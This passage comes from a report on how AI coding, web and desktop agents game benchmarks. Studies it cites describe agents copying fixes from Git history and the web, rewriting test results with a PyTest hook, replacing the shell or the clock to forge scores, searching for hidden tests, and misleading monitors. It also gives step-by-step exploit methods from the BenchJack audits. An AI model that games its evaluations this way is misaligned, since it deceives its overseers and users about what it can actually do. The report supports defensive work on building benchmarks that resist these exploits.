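| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3 | 76.1 | 0.3 |

The audit is better evidence of how the agent works than of how much it can do, as the paired scores show. The agent's 87.1% pass rate means it solved about 637 tasks, and it retrieved the fix for 63% of those, or about 400. In the strict harness, it solved only about 100 fewer tasks, so it could apparently solve some 300 of the 400 without the answer. Subtracting every retrieved fix from the score would have put the agent at about 32%, far below the 73.0% it reached in the strict harness.

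The gap also depends on the agent's effort setting. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 lost 3.8 to 5.2 points at its three lower effort settings, but 8.2 and 9.1 at the two highest. Jain concludes that newer and more sophisticated models retrieve answers far more often, though the GPT models in the study did not show the same increase.

Cursor has a commercial interest in this subject because it sells coding tools and has its own benchmark, CursorBench. CursorBench uses code from non-public repositories, and Jain recommends benchmarks of that kind. However, the results were unfavorable to Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, which had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it fell from ninth to last among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Jain lists.

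A more serious problem is that other studies disagree about the same models. On SWE-bench Pro, Jain found that Opus 4.6 lost less than one point when both the Git history and the web were closed off, while Gupta and colleagues found that it lost 6.9 points when only the history was. Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, said at a conference that Opus 4.6 tried to recover fixes from Git history at a rate of 25% and that it saw no such attempts by GPT models, but it did not give exact numbers of runs (AI Engineer, 2026). Yet Gupta and colleagues confirmed that GPT-5.4 had opened the fix on one task in 19.

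None of the three explains the disagreement, but prompts are a likely cause. Jain notes that attempts became more frequent when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. A builder therefore can't correct a score by subtracting a figure from someone else's study. The builder has to run the agent in their own harness with access to the answers blocked.

### New channels after each repair

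Poolside, a company that trains coding models, noticed the problem while training its model Laguna M.1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Over a weekend, the model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by about 20%, to roughly 64%. That would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models. The team became suspicious because the company's other benchmarks showed no such jump.

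Adams and colleagues quickly found the cause: the container images still had the later commits, and the agent was searching them for the reference solution. They removed these commits and reported the fault to the benchmark's builders. They also found it in Multi-SWE-bench and in the code that builds the images for SWE-PolyBench. In SWE-bench Multilingual, the other branches had been removed, but tags that could lead to the solution remained.

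After the history was removed, agents looked for answers on GitHub. The team tried blocking the site, but the harness needed it to set up agents and run the grader, and agents had legitimate reasons to read other projects' code there. Blocking it still worked well for the SWE-bench family. Agents then tried web archives, package registries and Bitbucket, another code-hosting site, though not all of these attempts succeeded.

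The team also added an instruction not to use online solutions or copy from other branches, tags or logs. In early tests, this reduced the behaviour in a model that was especially prone to it but did not end it. Adams and colleagues think that making the rule explicit also lets an evaluator fairly penalise an agent that breaks it.

They conclude that benchmark design alone can't solve the problem while agents have network access, because some copy of the answer will always be online. This is convincing for tasks that need the open web, but less so for SWE-bench tasks, since the paired runs show that an agent can attempt most of them offline.

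### Sealing the history and the network

A builder can remove the later history and leave the rest. In the procedure Rajendhran describes, the harness keeps the starting commit and everything that led to it. It removes all other branches and tags, along with the stored addresses of remote copies from which the agent could fetch the missing commits. It then clears Git's log of where branches used to point. Finally, it deletes every commit that nothing points to any more, because an agent that knows a commit's ID can open it even when no branch leads there. In its own version of *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI likewise removes only the history later than the issue.

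Cursor's strict harness goes further by deleting the whole .git folder before the agent starts and creating a new repository with a single commit. It restores the original history for scoring. This is simpler to get right because no forgotten tag can lead the agent to the answer, but the agent also loses access to the project's earlier history.

Cursor blocks network connections by default and uses a proxy to relay the agent's traffic only to approved package registries. Jain calls this a best-effort control. The agent may still be able to download the answer if an approved registry carries newer releases of the project it is repairing. To prevent this, a builder can install all the required packages in advance and block every connection, or use a copy of the registry that has no releases from after the task's date. Epoch AI blocks network access altogether.

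Superconductor chose a narrower block that covers only GitHub and the addresses that serve its files. After adding the block and cleaning up the history, the company reran the benchmark and found no reference to the accepted solution or any later commit. Only two agents tried to fetch the missing history. The ranking changed considerably, with Grok 4.5 at its highest effort setting, running in Cursor, dropping from first to eighth and Composer 2.5 from eighth to sixteenth.

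Banning commands is a weaker fix. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a test that forbids web retrieval and the commands "git log" and "git show". If the agent's software cannot disable these commands, the evaluators search the trajectory afterwards and count any successful run that used one as a failure. This can fail an agent for reading old history, which is ordinary work. In Superconductor's audit, all 339 agents ran Git commands, most often "git log", but only 49 retrieved the solution. The ban also still allows other commands that can display the same lines, such as those that compare versions or show who last changed each line.

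Even in a sealed sandbox, a model that saw the repair during training may be able to write it from memory, which would leave no trace in the history or on the network.

### What the repairs take away from real work

Developers routinely search the web while coding. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark with tasks that require knowledge from outside the project, notes that Codex and Claude Code increasingly offer web search too. Without web access, an agent can't read the documentation of an unfamiliar library, check how another project handled a similar problem, or open the links and images that some issue reports contain. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* accepts this loss because its evaluators consider leaked solutions the greater danger.

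Project history can show when a bug appeared, which change caused it and why somebody wrote a puzzling line. Removing only the later commits keeps this information, so it is the better choice when the test should resemble everyday maintenance. A single-commit repository suits a test of whether the agent can make repairs from the code alone.

Cursor's strict harness stopped agents from copying the fix, but it also removed their access to older history and general web search. Opus 4.8 would have that help in deployment, so losing it may explain part of the model's 14.1-point drop. Jain treats the difference in scores as a rough measure of the combined effect of closing these channels and does not separate their effects.

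Some tasks require network access, so a builder can't block it. In one task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for agents that work in a shell, the agent must extract the moves of a computer game from an online video. It needs the network to download the video, but it can also use the network to search for a written list of the moves, and Adams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 did so. In another Terminal-Bench task, an agent had to reproduce a program that renders images by following rays of light. It found a small published program of the same kind and drew on it without copying it outright. Adams and colleagues do not dismiss this as cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is a large part of programming.

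### Known fixes and new bugs

For a lookup, the three questions from the earlier procedure give different answers depending on whether the bug already has a fix.

| Situation in deployment | What the agent does | Could it do so? | Would it pass? | Would the user accept it? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bug | Copies the finished fix | No | – | – | Sandbox-made exploit |
| New bug | Copies the function from the newest release | Yes | No | – | Sandbox-made exploit |
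| New bug | Copies a solution from another project against its licence | Yes | Yes | No | Carried-over exploit |
| Bug with a known fix | Adapts the fix to the user's version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Legitimate shortcut |

When a coding test is built from an old bug, an agent can get the repaired function by downloading the newest release. An agent fixing a new bug in deployment can run the same command, but the newest release still has the bug. An auditor who asks only whether the agent could run the command in deployment would wrongly conclude that the exploit carries over.

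An agent can copy code against its licence whether the bug it is fixing is old or new. The program works and the tests pass, so the user may learn of the problem only when the code's owner complains. Sealing the sandbox hides this behaviour from the builder but doesn't make it less likely in deployment.

Fixes may already exist in real work other than backporting, such as when a colleague has finished the job on another branch. One of the agents in Superconductor's audit reasoned that the requested feature already existed on the main branch and copied the commit from there. This spoils a test of independent programming, but a user on a real team would probably be annoyed if the agent ignored finished work and wrote the feature again.

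A builder can also avoid the conflict by asking for something nobody has made yet. *SWE-Journey* does this by following each published task with newly generated requirements. In one of these, GPT-5.6 Sol had to add new controls for the labels on a chart's axes in Matplotlib, a plotting library. The agent looked up related code from the public project for reference, as a developer might, but still had to write the new controls itself.

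## Coding sandboxes: tests and graders within reach

An agent that can't find the answer may still be able to reach the program that scores its work. The easiest way to grade a finished run is to start the tests in the agent's container, which already holds the project, its packages and the agent's changes. But the agent may have altered something the grader depends on, such as a program it runs or a file it reads. Other harnesses move the agent's patch to a new container, but they read the result from printed output, which can include text printed by the agent's own code.

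### Reading tests, editing tests and altering scores

An agent that can read the tests can write code that passes them but fails on inputs they don't cover. This exploit carries over to deployment, because developers can read their project's tests too. The tests written with the original repair are an exception, because for a new bug neither they nor the repair exists yet.

An agent that can edit the tests can weaken them until they pass. Zhu, in *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, lists this as a flaw of SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. Developers often have to edit tests too, because new behaviour needs new tests. As with the disabled assertion, whether the exploit would work in real use depends on who reviews the patch.

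An agent that can alter its score can ignore the tests. It might write the file the harness reads the score from, or replace the function that calculates the score. Deployment has no such file or function, so these exploits are possible only in the sandbox.

A builder has to check for each kind of access separately. Zheng, Di and colleagues point out in *BenchShield* (2026) that an agent can sometimes overwrite the grader even when the tests are secret.

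### How one added file passes SWE-bench

The SWE-bench harness guards against edited tests by restoring them before it grades. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* shows how a patch can get around this with a configuration file of nine lines:

1. The agent submits a patch that adds the file to the project's top folder and leaves the bug alone.
2. The harness applies the patch in the container where the tests will run.
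3. The harness restores the test files that the original repair changed. The new configuration file is not on that list, so it stays.
4. PyTest, the program that runs the tests, automatically loads any configuration file with the right name. Many projects use such files to prepare test data.
5. The file registers a hook, a function that PyTest calls at a set point, in this case after each test. The hook changes every result to "passed".
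6. The harness reads the results, finds that all the required tests passed and counts the task as resolved.

The same file works on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

Some of this would also work in deployment. Many companies automatically test each proposed change using the configuration files it contains, so the hook would turn failures into passes there too. But a reviewer would see that the patch fixes nothing and rewrites test results. The exploit would therefore work only on teams that merge any change that passes its tests.

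### The BenchJack audit

The UC Berkeley researchers who described this flaw also built BenchJack, an automated auditor that looks for other flaws. In their study, published in May 2026, they first sorted known incidents into eight classes by cause.

| Flaw class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment or a process | In SWE-bench Verified, a file from the patch runs alongside the tests |
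| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | NetArena's public repository holds 5,000 questions with their answers |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs text from the agent as code | AgentBench's grader runs a submitted database answer as Python |
| Prompt injection | The answer can contain instructions to a judge model | WebArena inserts the answer into the judge's prompt without marking it off |
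| Weak string matching | The grader looks only for certain words | A WebArena answer that lists many values will contain the right one |
| Evaluation logic gaps | The grader skips a check or mishandles an error | MLE-bench does not count a crash during scoring as a failure |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader accepts results that the agent could have written | FrontierSWE reads a reward file that the agent can write in advance |
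| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't need | An AgentBench container has administrator rights and can control the host's other containers |

BenchJack guides a coding agent, Claude Code in this study, through three stages. In reconnaissance, the agent reads the benchmark's code and maps every place where the grader takes input that a tested model controls. In the flaw scan, it checks the code for the eight classes of flaw and records each flaw's location, severity and affected tasks. In exploit construction, it writes an exploit, runs the benchmark in the official way, studies the tasks on which the exploit still fails and tries again. The agent may not alter the benchmark beforehand, and the exploit may use only information and actions that a tested model would have.

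Most of the 219 flaws that BenchJack found in the 10 benchmarks affected either a single task or all of a benchmark's tasks. Isolation failures were less common than flaws in scoring logic, but a single one could make every task in a benchmark exploitable. On nine of the benchmarks, the exploits passed about 90% of tasks or more without solving any. On AgentBench, the exploit worked only on the database tasks.

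| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks exploited at first (%) | Tasks exploited after one round of patches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | Very long coding tasks | 100 | 100 |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | Work in a shell | 100 | 94.6 |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Bug repair | 100 | 80.0 |
| NetArena | Network management | 99.4 | 69.3 |
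| SWE-bench Pro | Longer repairs and features | 100 | 23.4 |
| AgentBench | Mixed tasks | 33.2 | 15.0 |
| OSWorld | Desktop use | 100 | 7.9 |
| WebArena | Web use | 100 | 6.4 |

These figures show how much of each benchmark an auditor could exploit, so a benchmark can score 100% in this table even if no agent on its leaderboard exploited it. BenchJack had the grader's source code and as many attempts as it needed, whereas an agent under test usually sees only the container for its task. The researchers say they did not show models using these exploits in normal runs, and that some exploits might be hard for a model to devise.

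Zheng and colleagues examined 456 agent trajectories from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks and found exploits or attempted exploits in 69%. This is not a general rate, because they chose which trajectories to study and some of the exploits came from runs in which someone had set out to elicit them. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run and the median first success at 76%, usually after honest work. An auditor who reads only the beginning and end of a trajectory will therefore miss many exploits.

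Agents also search for tests that aren't in the sandbox. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), coding agents worked on hard, unpublished problems in a sandbox with the known leaks closed. Nearly every model still tried to obtain the answer without solving the problem, and some searched the file system for hidden tests. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. The study did not include GPT models.

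### Why patches fail in a shared environment

In the patching study, a second coding agent received each exploit with the list of flaws and repaired the benchmark. BenchJack then attacked the repaired version. The old exploits almost entirely stopped working, but BenchJack often found new ones, and the rate fell by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. A builder who reran only the old exploits would have concluded that all ten were safe.

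The researchers continued with those four: SWE-bench Pro, AgentBench, OSWorld and WebArena. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of each benchmark's tasks were exploitable, and BenchJack could no longer exploit any on OSWorld or WebArena. This is good evidence that the obvious exploits no longer work, though another auditor might find one that BenchJack missed.

Terminal-Bench shows why the other benchmarks were harder to repair. Its agent has full administrator rights in the container where the harness later runs the tests. To stop agents from forging results in advance, the patch made the harness print random markers around the test output and ignore everything outside them. BenchJack's exploit replaced the shell, the program that runs the test script, with a fake one that let the harness print its markers as usual but inserted a forged pass between them. The patch failed because the markers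 showed only that the text came from the test run, and the agent controlled the program that produced it.

Other patches failed in similar ways. SWE-bench Verified began to reject submissions containing any of the known configuration files, so BenchJack moved its code to an ordinary part of the project that Python loads when the tests start. SkillsBench deleted suspicious files below a certain size, so BenchJack padded its files with comments until they exceeded the limit. In FrontierSWE, a clean-up script searched for an untouched copy of Python and picked one the agent had put there.

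Each of these repairs depended on something else in the same container, which the agent could also change. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* reports that the best predictor of whether a patch held was whether the grader's input came from a different user account, process or container than the agent's. SWE-bench Pro's patches moved the program that reads the test results out of the container, made the grader's working folder read-only and turned off the network. After that, no exploit worked on the 465 tasks from non-Python projects. Some still worked on Python projects because the program reading the results accepted printed lines saying that a test had passed.

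### Which behaviour carries over to real repositories

*ImpossibleBench* measures what agents do when they can pass only by breaking their instructions. It takes tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and changes the tests so that they contradict the written task. In one version, one expected value is wrong, so a test might require 3 where a correct function returns 2. In the other, two tests require different results from the same call. The agent's instructions are to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is faulty, so any pass counts as cheating.

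Five leading models of 2025 passed between 39% and 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests had been changed to expect one wrong value. GPT-5 had the highest rate, but it passed only 2.9% of the short problems altered in the same way. No honest solution could pass the altered tests, so these rates are weak evidence of how often an agent would cheat on a task with correct tests.

Most of the methods would work as well in a real repository. Some agents wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected value. Others counted how often the test had called a function and changed the answer to match. In a task from Django, a test required one error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrapped the code in an object that counts as equal to any string. Both comparisons passed, but later comparisons in a user's program would also pass, even when they should fail. This is a carried-over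 exploit, because the fault is in the product itself and the automated tests still pass.

Edited tests are harder to judge. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found a test in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, that wrongly expected two references to the same class to differ. It reversed the assertion and said so in its summary. A maintainer would probably have welcomed the change if editing tests had not been explicitly banned. Given the ban, the agent should have stopped, but the user at least learned about the edit and could undo it. Counting this edit and GPT-5's false equality in the same rate mixes a minor breach with a serious fault.

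The experiment also compared three levels of access to the tests. When agents could not see the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but they also did worse on ordinary tasks. When they could read the tests but not change them, their performance on ordinary tasks recovered. With read-only access, cheating fell most for models that mainly edited tests, since this did not stop agents from writing code tailored to the tests. Claude and Qwen models edited tests in more than 79% of their successful cheats on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks.

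Giving an agent read-only access to tests is closer to everyday development than hiding them, since programmers normally run a project's tests while they work. A builder can leave the existing tests readable, keep the tests written for the repair out of the sandbox, and restore all of them before grading.

Most coding sandboxes also give the agent no way to report that a test is wrong. When *ImpossibleBench* let agents end the run and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. A developer can raise such a problem with a colleague, so some of this cheating might not happen in a workplace where the agent could ask as easily. Stricter instructions also cut GPT-5's rate, from 92% to 1% on contradictory short problems but only from 66% to 54% on the SWE-bench tasks.

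A builder can deliberately leave tests within an agent's reach to see whether it uses them when it could also do the task honestly. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants tests and solutions in the sandbox and records whether the agent accesses them. Builders then don't have to guess from the finished code whether the agent cheated, though an agent that cheats in some other way is counted as honest.

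### Timers and scoring functions

In some coding tasks, the agent has to make a program faster, so the grader measures how long the program takes to run. If the agent's code runs in the same process as the timer, it can replace the clock function with one that understates the elapsed time.

*Frontier-Eng* (2026), a benchmark of 47 engineering tasks, shows how much would depend on that clock. One task asks for a faster version of attention, a calculation used in language models, and scores it as

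score = 10⁹ / (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n)

The running times in nanoseconds for n different settings are t₁ to tₙ, and the denominator is their geometric mean. Suppose a program takes 100,000 nanoseconds in one setting and 400,000 in another. The geometric mean is 200,000, so the score is 5,000. If the agent makes the clock show a tenth of the true time, the score rises to 50,000, though the program is no faster. A user who runs it in deployment would gain nothing, so the exploit is a product of the sandbox.

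METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported such cases in June 2025. According to *ImpossibleBench*, models such as o3 replaced the time function to deceive the scoring program in RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* reports exploits in more than 30% of runs.

*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes one of the tasks, on which the rate of reward hacking was almost 100%. The agent had to speed up a script that trains a model while keeping the trained model's weights nearly the same. The grader measured the training time and compared the new weights with a reference copy. An agent could skip the training and copy the reference weights. This shortcut wouldn't be available in deployment either, because a user trains a model to get weights that don't exist yet.

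Newer agents have also tried to uncover hidden tests and answers. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some runs, the model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

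As a result, METR could not settle on a score. It measures an agent's time horizon, which is roughly how long humans take to do tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Count as successes | More than 270 | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Its standard method counts the runs as failures, but the agent may have been able to do some of those tasks, as in the paired runs on copied fixes. Leaving the runs out removes much of the evidence on the longest tasks.

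*Frontier-Eng* checks the attention program's results before timing it and makes the grader's files read-only. For another task, it generates test data during grading so that an agent can't store the answers in advance. But read-only files don't protect a clock function that is already in memory, and a program might do the full calculation during the check and skip it during the timed run. A safer grader starts the submitted program in a separate process, times it with a clock outside the container, and checks the output of the timed runs.

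### Grading a copy in a clean environment

The most effective repair is to grade the agent's work somewhere the agent has never been:

1. The harness stops every process that the agent left running and copies out only the files that the task asks for.
2. It starts a new container from a clean image and adds those files.
3. It adds the tests, their configuration and the expected results from the builder's own copy.
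4. The submitted code runs in a process of its own, and the grader compares the outputs from outside that process.
5. The harness takes the score directly from the grader. A crash, a timeout or a missing result never counts as a pass.

Zheng and colleagues estimated how well each common safeguard would prevent exploits on its own. They traced 419 exploits and attempted exploits across 178 task packages and asked whether the safeguard would have made each one impossible.

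| Safeguard | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Separate grading environment | Closes 82–95% of the affected packages for each of four kinds of opening: seeing protected information, changing the grader's files, passing in undeclared files and supplying the score |
| Grader's files hidden until grading | Prevents most exposure of protected information |
| Task files read-only | Closes about a third of the packages where the agent could change the grader's files |
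| Agent without administrator rights | Closes about half of the packages for protected information and for the grader's files |
| Network blocked | Closes 2% |

The estimate assumes that an agent won't look for another exploit when one is blocked, but the patching study gives good reason to doubt this. The figure for network blocking is also low partly because most exploits in this collection are local. On SWE-bench Pro, in contrast, agents copied answers mainly from the web.

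Copying the tests in late is only part of the fix. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) explains that Terminal-Bench adds its tests to the container right before they run. The agent can't read them while it works, but it can still alter the shell that will run them. The guideline also recommends giving agents unrestricted access, because fighting with permissions makes a task hard in an uninteresting way. The checklist that accompanies BenchJack recommends restricting it. A builder can largely avoid this choice by grading in a separate container, since administrator rights in one container give no control over another.

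Some builders keep the grader in the agent's container and protect it in several ways. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of advanced software engineering, adds its grading criteria only after the agent's turn, stops leftover processes and checks the grader program's digital fingerprint. It also flags signs of tampering, such as a reward file that existed before grading. These measures help detect known exploits, but Terminal-Bench's markers also looked secure until BenchJack replaced the shell.

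#### What a clean environment can't fix

SWE-bench already grades the patch in a separate container, but the nine-line configuration file still works there because it is part of the patch. Unit tests have to run the agent's code, which can interfere with the results if it runs in the same process as the tests. The submitted code therefore needs its own process. Many existing tests call a project's functions directly, so running the code separately can mean rewriting the tests.

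A submitted file can also change how the grader checks it. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in Lean, a language whose software checks mathematical proofs. The agent's file contained a setting that turned off the central check, followed by a false proof. The grader rebuilt everything from scratch in its own environment but still applied the agent's setting and gave full marks. Some graders also open submitted data in a format that can run code as it loads, which could let the agent run its own code during grading. Wherever possible, the grader should take its settings from the environment's builder and accept only plain data.

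Isolation did not help when a grader treated a failure as a pass. An earlier version of Terminal-Bench counted a run as successful if every test in the results had passed, so a run with no test results also counted as successful. BenchJack's checklist recommends running every task with an agent that submits nothing and investigating any score above zero.

A clean environment also cannot show how the agent got a correct result. In another task that Zheng and colleagues describe, the agent had to work out which customer records belonged together. It found the hidden answers in a public repository and submitted them in the required format. The file was correct, so inspecting it could not have revealed the copying.

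For such cases a builder still needs the trajectory. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* now requires a trajectory for every passing run and gives exploits a score of zero. But a model that reads trajectories can be misled. In *ImpossibleBench*, monitors caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating on SWE-bench tasks. They accepted one agent's claim that it had kept an outdated setting for compatibility with older software, even though the task was to replace that setting. Zheng and colleagues found that a detector with only the trajectory and the result was right in 36% of cases, while a system that also had the harness's records of which files reached the grader was right in 96%. They chose tasks that were hard to judge without such records, so the difference may be smaller on other tasks.

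A stricter grader can also reject legitimate solutions. Since its patch, SWE-bench Verified rejects any submission that changes certain configuration files, even if a correct fix requires it. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) uses successful exploits to repair graders, then checks that legitimate solutions can still pass. A builder can likewise run the known exploits and several different legitimate solutions after every change to the grader.

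## Web and desktop sandboxes: cloned sites and checks on the final screen

In a web or desktop task, the agent posts a message, edits a file or looks something up. These tasks rarely end with code that a grader can run, so the grader inspects the agent's reply, the page in the browser, or the files and settings on the machine. The environment's builder has to decide in advance which of these results will count as success, and an agent may be able to produce them without doing the task.

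### How builders clone a site or a desktop

WebArena, the best-known set of cloned sites, has 812 tasks. *Surfer 2* (2025) lists its six sites as GitLab, Reddit, an online shop, the shop's management system, OpenStreetMap and Wikipedia. In the original experiments, GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks and people completed 78.24% (*WebArena*, 2023).

The cloned sites run on the tester's own servers and always start with the same data. WebArena-Lite is a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reset the containers that hold the sites and recreated the saved logins before a test, so the agent started with its accounts already set up.

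*WebChoreArena* (2025), which reuses WebArena's grading method, describes three checks. The first compares the text of the agent's answer with a reference. It can require an exact match, require only that the answer contains the reference, or use a language model to judge whether the two mean the same. The second compares the address of the final page with the expected address. After the agent has finished, the third reads chosen page elements, such as the price field of a product that the agent had to reprice.

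OSWorld is the desktop counterpart of WebArena, which tests agents on websites. Its 369 tasks use ordinary programs such as LibreOffice, Thunderbird and Chrome in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes how each task starts from a saved snapshot of the machine and ends with a check of its final state. The grader runs outside the virtual machine. It fetches a file, a setting or a command's output from the machine and compares it with the expected value.

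Both benchmarks mostly ignore the path the agent took. This is sensible because people also reach the same result through different menus and links, but it means that success has to be judged from the final state alone.

### Answer files that the browser can open

In WebArena, the settings file for each task contained the reference answer and was stored on the computer that ran the agent's browser. A browser can open files on its own computer through addresses that begin with "file://". *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* describes an exploit that opened the settings file this way at the start of every task, then either gave the reference answer or went to the reference address and stopped.

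The exploit passed all 812 tasks, but with help that an agent under test would not normally have. For tasks that check the contents of a page, it used a stand-in site that displayed the required text. For tasks with a judge model, it replaced the judge with a program that always approved. The 335 tasks that WebArena grades only on the text of the answer were easier to exploit, because an agent could pass most of them just by repeating what it had read.

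WebArena's answers are also on the public internet. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that an agent with web access can retrieve a benchmark's answers during a run. They recommend that closed, self-hosted sites allow connections only to approved addresses. This keeps the agent from downloading the answers, but it can still open a copy on its own computer through a file address, which needs no network. To prevent that, a builder has to move the answers off the agent's computer or block file addresses in the browser, and preferably do both.

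In deployment, nobody has written an answer file for the user's request. Both exploits are therefore impossible there.

### Text checks that accept almost anything

If a grader only checks whether the correct number, say "6", appears somewhere in the reply, an agent can pass by listing every number from 0 to 999. BenchJack, the automated auditor also used on the coding benchmarks, submitted this list along with a few words such as "yes", "no" and "none". That single reply passed 52 of WebArena's 812 tasks, even after a first round of patches had limited the length of answers and closed other loopholes.

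An agent could send this reply to a real user, but a shop owner who asks how many orders are late would learn nothing from a thousand numbers. The exploit counts as a product of the sandbox because it is worthless in real use.

*AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes a WebArena task that asked how long a route would take. The agent answered "45 + 8 minutes" and passed, although the correct answer was 63 minutes. A real traveller might also believe that answer and discover the error only on the road. Nothing suggests that the agent was trying to exploit the check, but if an agent deliberately gave plausible guesses instead of looking things up, that would be a carried-over exploit.

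### Files and pages that look finished

For about 300 OSWorld tasks, the grader takes its evidence from the virtual machine that the agent controls. BenchJack passed these tasks without doing the work, either by writing the smallest file that would satisfy the check or by making a command print the expected text. In real use, someone who opened such a file would usually notice the problem, but if the file went straight into an archive, the problem might stay hidden for months.

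Writing a file without using the application can be a legitimate shortcut. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) presents an agent that can click, type and run shell commands on the same machine. If it used a script to fill in a spreadsheet correctly, most users would be happy with the result. But a test passed this way would not show whether the agent can operate the spreadsheet program.

One OSWorld task had a much more dangerous weakness. The agent had to change the list of favourite applications, and the grader ran the resulting setting as Python code on the computer that did the grading. An agent could put code in the setting to overwrite the scores of all the remaining tasks. This exploit is impossible in real use, where there are no task scores to overwrite.

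OSWorld also includes about 30 impossible tasks, to test whether the agent notices. The grader passed any run whose last action was a declaration of failure, even if the agent had not looked at the screen. BenchJack's first patch required at least three other actions beforehand, but the next exploit waited before giving up and still passed 29 tasks. This exploit would also work in real use, because a user would probably believe an agent that reported a task as impossible, though they would object on learning that it had not tried.

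| What the agent does | Could it do so in deployment? | Would it pass? | Would the user accept it? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens or downloads the answer file | No | – | – | Sandbox-made exploit |
| Runs code on the grader's computer | No | – | – | Sandbox-made exploit |
| Lists a thousand possible answers | Yes | No | – | Sandbox-made exploit |
| Writes an empty shell of a file, which the user opens | Yes | No | – | Sandbox-made exploit |
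| Writes an empty shell of a file, which nobody opens | Yes | Yes | No | Carried-over exploit |
| Declares a task impossible without trying | Yes | Yes | No | Carried-over exploit |
| Produces the correct file with a script | Yes | Yes | Yes | Legitimate shortcut |

### Correct runs that graders failed

Dong and colleagues audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two models, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model, reviewed every run with its screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models disagreed.

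| Benchmark | Failed runs audited | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Share of verdicts wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3 |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall share is 10.4% to 22.0%, and the figures for single benchmarks are much less certain. The causes differ more clearly between benchmarks. WebArena's text check rejected a correct list of five book recommendations. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. AssistantBench uses the open web, where a search for a restaurant ended at an error page on one search engine and a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to block bots) on another.

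WorkArena, which tests office work in the business software ServiceNow, checks the records in the system. The audit found no wrong verdicts among the 24 it examined there. That is encouraging but weak evidence, since a benchmark with a 10% error rate would produce 24 correct verdicts about 8% of the time.

Gan and colleagues reviewed GPT-5.5's failures on WebArena-Lite in four settings. They changed a verdict only if the recorded evidence showed that the agent had met the request. In each setting, they found 9 to 14 wrongly failed tasks out of 165. In total, 47 of the 468 failing verdicts, or about 10%, were wrong.

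Such errors can also distort comparisons. In one set-up, raising the limit from 15 to 25 actions seemed to reduce the agent's passes from 49 to 43. After the review, the figures were 58 and 57, so nearly all of the apparent decline came from the grader.

### Wrong runs that graders passed

Neither audit covered runs that had passed, so their corrections can only raise a score. An agent's true score could still be lower than its benchmark score.

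There is less evidence on wrongly passed runs. The "45 + 8 minutes" answer is a documented case, and Zhu lists problematic text matching as a flaw of WebArena. The checklist team behind that finding, UIUC Kang Lab, also rates how well a benchmark's grader separates success from failure, giving WebArena 50 out of 100 and OSWorld 66.7. These ratings count design faults and do not measure how often a grader is wrong. BenchJack's results do not measure this either, because they show what an auditor could pass on purpose.

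Wrong passes and wrong failures can cancel out in the score. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks, and a review finds 6 wrong verdicts among the passes and 6 among the failures. The corrected score is still 40, but the grader was wrong about 12 tasks. Another agent may benefit from wrong passes without being hurt by wrong failures. An auditor should therefore sample the passes and the failures separately and report both error rates.

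The sample needs to include screenshots as well as text. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one of the two models detected 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and the other detected 6 instead of 10.
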